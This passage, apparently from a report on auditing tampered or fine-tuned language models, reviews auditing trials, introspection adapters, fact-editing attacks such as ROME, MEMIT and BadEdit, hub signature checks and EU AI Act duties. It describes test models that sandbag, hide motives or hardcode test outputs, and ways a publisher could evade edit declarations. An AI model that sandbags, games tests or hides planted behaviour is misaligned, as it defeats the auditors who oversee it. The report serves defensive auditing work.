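When the agent had text completion without the helper, it never used the tool in two-thirds of attempts. When it had prefilling, it often supplied words that the suspect model would probably have written anyway. The helper had a large effect on the scores even though the underlying methods stayed the same, which is good evidence that how the agent used a tool mattered.

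A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the suspect model about a third as often as agents that had only chat, and half of those that read the summaries followed up ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Steering a model towards honesty made it confess to faults it did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about coding and puzzles. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

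These failures may be partly due to the choice of agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model and dated by late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. But the sandbagging trial shows that people can have the same difficulty, since the blue team set aside a probe that pointed to Cedar.

### Models that describe their own training

A more recent tool, presented in *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), makes a fine-tuned model describe its own learned behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into about 600 versions with known behaviours, then trained one LoRA adapter that produces these descriptions when added to any of the versions. An auditor can add the same adapter to a suspect model derived from Llama 3.3 70B and ask it what is unusual about its behaviour.

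On AuditBench, an agent with this adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for text completion with a helper, so the adapter's advantage may be very small. With the adapter, the Llama copy of the model with the hidden motive also admitted 16 of its 52 habits, compared with two without it, but it never stated the motive.

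The adapter gave a weaker signal for Cedar and Oak. With it, 33.0% of their answers described some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that don't sandbag. An auditor couldn't accuse a publisher on that evidence, but it might justify running the training test that exposed Cedar.

Using a model's training data can make its self-reports more reliable. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) build a separate adapter for each suspect model, using only the model and its training data. The method detected all seven behaviours the researchers had planted. Introspection adapters missed some of them and reported wrong behaviours instead. The new method roughly halved the rate of such false reports.

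If the auditor has no training data, fine-tuning the model further may reveal a hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to do this with a small, fixed set of examples and without knowing the trigger. The method worked in controlled settings, but it still needs to be compared with other auditing methods.

### Are the test models too easy?

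A common objection to these trials is that a single narrow, planted change is easier to detect than a real one. Minder and colleagues found some support for this when mixing unrelated documents into the training data weakened the traces of the change in a model's activations.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the objection on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. The auditing agent had to predict whether an edit like this would change the model's behaviour.

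The researchers gave the agent three tools that had helped in earlier auditing games, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders. The agent did no better with any of them than it did by reading the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a planted quirk often appears in the activations as a subject unrelated to the prompt, such as chocolate when the prompt is about tax. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

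This result supports the objection only in part, because explaining a visible mistake differs from finding a hidden behaviour. The objection also matters less when an auditor is looking for deliberate tampering. An attacker who adds one false fact or backdoor makes the same kind of narrow change that the test models contain, although a careful attacker would mix in other data. Deliberate training can also make a model harder to catch. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models never had to reason in writing about when to underperform, whereas a model that developed the behaviour by itself might have to.

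The success of auditing tools depends heavily on how researchers train the test models. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents without KTO and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with KTO. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also finds that interpretability results depend strongly on the training method. A tool's score on one kind of test model therefore does not reliably predict its score on another.

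Researchers are trying to make more realistic test models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of good examples alone, then moving the weights part of the way back towards the base model. Its measures of realism correlated with how auditors later performed. But the study used only medical models and warns that researchers could improve the measures without making the models more realistic.

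Auditors have also investigated at least one unintended change. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic says natural language autoencoders helped trace this to training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not. Karvonen and colleagues found that a Claude model could guess the cause from a description of the problem alone, so the case doesn't show that the auditors needed the autoencoders.

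### The value of a trusted original

In the sandbagging trial, the blue team was not allowed to work out which public models the suspects came from, because it could then have compared their scores. That comparison might have been its best evidence. The harmless models could score at most five points below their originals on the tasks in the game, but Cedar scored far below Llama 3.3 70B on several, so a simple benchmark comparison would have exposed it.

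Someone who downloads a modified version of a public model can make this comparison, but an outside evaluator of a new model usually can't. The closest substitute is to compare the new model with an earlier one from the same developer. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, lists similarity to previous generations, audit results and trials on test models among the evidence it considered when reviewing a risk report from Anthropic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave the same simulated research tasks to a pre-release Claude model, two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 to see whether any would sabotage safety work.

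Finding that a model differs from an earlier one does not show whether the change is harmful. In the trial with the three saboteurs, all five models, including the two harmless ones, scored worse for misalignment than the released Sonnet 4.5. Comparison with the released model would have flagged all five, and the researcher would still have had to read the conversations to tell the saboteurs from the harmless models.

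A fault can be harder to detect when the earlier model already has it. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two of the AuditBench behaviours. When fine-tuning added the behaviours after they had trained the adapter, the model described one in 22% of answers and the other in 26%. When the model they used as the original already had the behaviours, these figures fell to 8% and 10%.

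## Certification, law and current practice

Someone who uploads an edited model to a public hub has not agreed to an inspection, unlike the people who altered the models in the auditing trials. For most models, the parts of the EU's AI Act in force in December 2026 require no test for hidden changes, so users depend on what the hub checks and what the publisher chooses to disclose.

### What model hubs check

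Hugging Face has scanned uploaded files for malicious code for years. The danger is greatest with pickle, an older format for weights that can run a program on the computer that loads it. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule a company could enforce before using a model. Such measures protect the computer but can't detect a false fact edited into a model, because the edited weights are still ordinary numbers.

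An uploader can also name the base model on the model's page, but Youssef and colleagues noted that the platforms don't verify this claim.

In a July 2023 demonstration, the company Mithril Security used ROME to make GPT-J, a model from the research group EleutherAI, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. It uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. If EleutherAI had signed its own model, the missing signature would have exposed the copy, but only to users who checked for it.

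Real attacks of this kind could easily go unreported. Youssef and colleagues argue that people who notice a false answer will probably blame the model's ordinary unreliability rather than tampering. They rate people who build or fine-tune models as the least vulnerable, because these people have the skills to choose their sources carefully. They rate people who only read what others have written with a model as the most vulnerable, because these readers may not know that a model was involved. Such readers can't check the model themselves, which is a good argument for checking models at the hub.

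CoSAI recommends that hubs verify signatures after upload and reject models whose signatures are invalid or whose folders contain files missing from the signed list. It concedes that this adds little for users who verify signatures themselves. Many don't, so the hub's check could be more useful than CoSAI suggests, though it would still only confirm who signed the model.

### Three proposals for edited models

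Youssef and colleagues propose three measures aimed at edits. The most demanding is to verify updates by confirming that a published model results from the procedure its publisher describes. They want this for every kind of update, including fine-tuning and separately stored adapters.

A hub could check a declared edit by repeating it. Youssef and colleagues cite a test in which MEMIT took almost 170 seconds to edit ten facts in LLaMA-7B. The hub would need the base model, the facts, the code and its random settings. Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat or prove. A publisher could get past either check by hiding a false claim in the declared data.

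A simpler proposal is the "Edit Declaration Badge". Publishers would voluntarily list the editing methods they used and the facts they changed. In return, the hub would give their models a badge and a prominent place in its collections. This requires little more than a form, but it is the easiest of the three proposals to cheat. A publisher could declare nine harmless corrections, omit a tenth edit that inserts a false claim, and still gain the badge and a larger audience.

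The badge would be more reliable if the hub compared each declaration with the weights. Suppose the publisher made all ten edits with MEMIT and did nothing else to the model. Subtracting the base model's weights would then give a difference of rank ten, one more than the nine declared edits can explain. The publisher could evade this check by fine-tuning the model after the edits, which would raise the rank far above ten and make it useless for counting edits. The publisher could also attach the lie to a subject already on the list. Both edits would then use the same key, and the rank would stay at nine. To catch this, the hub would have to ask the model about other facts concerning the nine subjects.

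The third proposal is a model that only the holder of a private key can edit safely. Editing it without the key would damage its general abilities, and users would notice. The model's creator could keep the key or share it with trusted developers. Youssef and colleagues admit that such a model may be hard to build, and they don't describe how to build one.

Even a working version would leave several ways to cheat. The key's owner, or an employee who stole the key, could still plant an edit. Others could leave the weights unchanged and store the false fact in a separate memory, as some editing methods already do. An attacker could also train a different model to imitate the protected one, then edit the imitation.

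The key might also create a legal problem. The European Commission (2025) exempts some open-source models from part of the AI Act's paperwork, but only if anyone may alter them freely. A publisher who grants that right in the licence but uses the key to prevent changes might lose the exemption.

### Certificates for a particular file

A certificate for a model should lapse when someone changes the model. Digital signatures already make this possible, because an edit changes the file's hash. CoSAI distinguishes between claims about a file's integrity, how it was made, and its properties, such as a score on a named test. Organisations other than the publisher can add signed claims, so a testing laboratory could sign a statement that the model with a given hash passed a specific set of tests. The statement would no longer match the model if someone changed even one weight.

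CoSAI recommends signing a model both when training ends and when it is released, because an insider could tamper with it in between. If the laboratory tests the model before the second signature, it should check that the two hashes match.

Such a certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it. Inserting a single false fact barely changes a model's score on general benchmarks, so a laboratory that ran only those could certify a tampered model in good faith. Like a signature, it wouldn't cover quantised copies. Any edit would invalidate the certificate, even one meant to correct a mistake, which could discourage publishers from fixing errors.

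### Tampering with high-risk systems

The AI Act requires outside assessment only for some of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as biometric identification and deciding whether someone is creditworthy. An AI safety component can also count as high-risk if it falls under the product laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices. The bank's loan system from the earlier backdoor example falls under Annex III, but a chatbot or news summariser usually falls outside both lists.

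Article 15(5) is the rule closest to this subject. According to *Article 15* on the European Commission's website, high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Their providers must also take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks including data poisoning, which manipulates the training data, and model poisoning, which manipulates "pre-trained components used in training".

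A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model for loan decisions would therefore have to consider whether someone had planted a backdoor in it. The duty is less clear for a company that runs the downloaded model unchanged, since it has not used the model in training. The general duty to resist tampering might still apply, but a publisher who hides a backdoor in its own model is unlikely to count as an unauthorised third party.

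The article doesn't name any detection method. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail, and the high-risk rules were postponed partly because the standards were late.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must assess whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Under *Article 43*, the system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only its current user will keep using it.

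The definition, which appears in Springlex's *Article 96*, requires that the provider did not plan the change in the original assessment and that the change affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. *Recital 128*, on the European Commission's website, is slightly broader because it mentions changes that "may affect" compliance. The recital helps to interpret the law but can't override the definition.

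This test doesn't depend on how much computing the change took, so it suits edits well. Correcting the name of Germany's chancellor in a loan system would probably not count as a substantial modification. A backdoor that approves any application containing a secret phrase almost certainly would, even if it took two minutes to plant.

However, the rule depends on someone noticing the change. A provider may not know that an edit has had side effects, and one that planted a backdoor won't report it. For most Annex III uses, including credit decisions, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so a provider that planted a backdoor would also carry out the new assessment, despite having a strong reason to hide the backdoor. Biometric systems may need assessment by an outside body, depending on which technical standards the provider has applied.

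Planned changes create another gap. A provider that describes monthly factual updates in its original assessment could make them without a new assessment. This is a sensible way to keep a system current, but someone at the company could slip an undeclared edit into a routine update. If the provider recorded the model's hashes before and after each update, along with the declared facts, an auditor could later check for such edits.

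### Who becomes responsible

Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, the original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless they clearly ruled out high-risk uses. This could give the new provider some of the material that comparison methods need, although the article doesn't expressly mention the original weights.

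The same article requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies the model inside it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open. A company building a loan system could use this agreement to demand a signed file and the hash of the base model, though it would struggle to reach one with an anonymous uploader.

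These rules leave much undefined, especially how large a change must be to count as a substantial modification. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on such modifications.

### The computing threshold for general-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. As a guide, the Commission counts a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, classed as having "systemic risk", have further duties, including adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

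Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model takes on these duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The suggested indicator is that the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

A modifier who can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The Commission reasoned that the original provider can't be expected to foresee the effects of a change this large. It also acknowledged that few modifications at the time were likely to qualify.

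A fact edit uses far less computation than the limit. The ten MEMIT edits took 170 seconds. Even if the graphics card performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is a generous estimate, the total would be 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. The lower of the two fixed limits is about 200,000 times as high, so the card would have to keep editing for more than a year to reach it.

Most fine-tuning also falls far below the lower limit. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. Fine-tuning a model with eight billion weights on 200,000 news articles of 1,000 tokens each would therefore take about 10¹⁹ operations, less than a three-thousandth of that limit. So the publisher of the news summariser with hidden political edits would normally have none of a provider's duties for either the honest fine-tuning or the edits.

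If a small edit like the one Hazra and colleagues made weakened the safeguards of a model with systemic risk, a regulator might still argue that the risk had changed significantly. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the rule more narrowly, referring only to modifications above the one-third limit. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

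The computing-power threshold makes sense for its main purpose, deciding who has to write the documentation. Requiring a copyright policy from everyone who edits a model to correct a name would be unreasonable. But the computing power used for an edit is a poor guide to the harm it can do, since BadEdit planted a working backdoor with 15 sample texts.

A modifier who crosses the limit wouldn't necessarily have to test for hidden changes either. For an ordinary general-purpose model, they would only have to document the change and the new data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full duties, including testing, and has to notify the Commission.

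When the original provider edits a model, the Commission treats the new version as the same model and expects the provider to keep the documentation up to date. The provider might therefore have to record an edit that an outsider could make without telling anyone.

Providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk don't have to keep the technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The Commission treats the developer who uploads a model as its provider, not the hub that hosts it. The models that outsiders can edit most easily may therefore have the least documentation.

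### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of them shortly before then. The table shows the rules' status after the postponement.

| Rule | What it means for a changed model | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | The provider keeps its documentation current, and a modifier has duties only after a significant change | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
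| Extra duties for models with systemic risk | The provider tests the model and protects it against attack | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Article 15(5) | The provider protects a high-risk system against tampering | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Article 25 | Whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider | Same as Article 15(5) |
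| Article 43(4) | A substantial modification requires a new assessment | 2 August 2026 on paper |

The postponement doesn't name the part of the Act that contains Article 43, so the general start date of 2 August 2026, given in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, seems to apply to it. But the Article 43 assessment measures a system against requirements that don't apply until the end of 2027 at the earliest, so in practice it seems that nobody can yet be required to repeat an assessment because of an edit.

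General-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. High-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An edit to one matrix might well not count as a design change, so an older loan system could remain exempt even after someone had tampered with it. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

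The Omnibus also strengthened outside auditing. The AI Office can order companies under its supervision to give access to their AI systems and preserve data, and it can appoint independent auditors. These powers cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines, but not a small publisher's edited copy of someone else's model. A company that refuses an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. An auditor appointed by the Office could ask for earlier versions of a model and compare them, which most participants in the auditing trials could not do.

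### Rules outside the EU

When Youssef and colleagues surveyed the law in early 2025, they singled out Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act for recognising that models can be deliberately altered. They found little on the subject elsewhere. Australia and Japan had no specific AI laws, and the United States had just revoked its 2023 executive order on AI safety. Where California's AI Transparency Act and China's rules on generative AI dealt with risk at all, they concentrated on training and its data.

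It also criticised the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic for studying the risks of models as their makers built them and neglecting later changes. That criticism applies less now, because the institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) ran the sandbagging trial and Anthropic has tested auditors on models it altered itself. These were research exercises, however, and created no duty for anyone who publishes a modified model.

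### Methods and duties side by side

The table lists the best available method for answering each of the four questions about a changed model, and any duty under the AI Act to use that method.

| Question | Best available method | Access needed | Maturity | Duty in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the edit do what its author claimed? | Free-form questions, including paraphrases and consequences, put to the edited and original models | Text outputs of both models | Usable now, but the standard scores are too generous | None specific to edits |
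| Did it do anything else? | Comparison of weights and logits, followed by targeted questions | Both models' weights | Research tools that work on many planted changes and that a careful attacker can evade | Adversarial testing for models with systemic risk, with no set method |
| Is this the publisher's file? | A digital signature | The file and the publisher's verified identity | Ready for use, but adoption is patchy | None to sign or to check signatures |
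| Did the model come from the declared procedure? | Repeating a small edit, or a cryptographic proof of fine-tuning | For an edit, the base model, code and facts; for a proof, the proof and the public commitments | Repeating edits is practical; proofs of fine-tuning are slow prototypes | Some providers must document their training, but none must prove it |

Signatures would be the easiest of these to make compulsory, because the tools exist and checking a signature takes almost no effort. A hub could require them without a new law. The second question is much harder to turn into a rule. A legislator could require a comparison with the base model, but would have no basis for setting a pass mark, because no method yet has a known error rate on real changes, as opposed to ones planted for testing.
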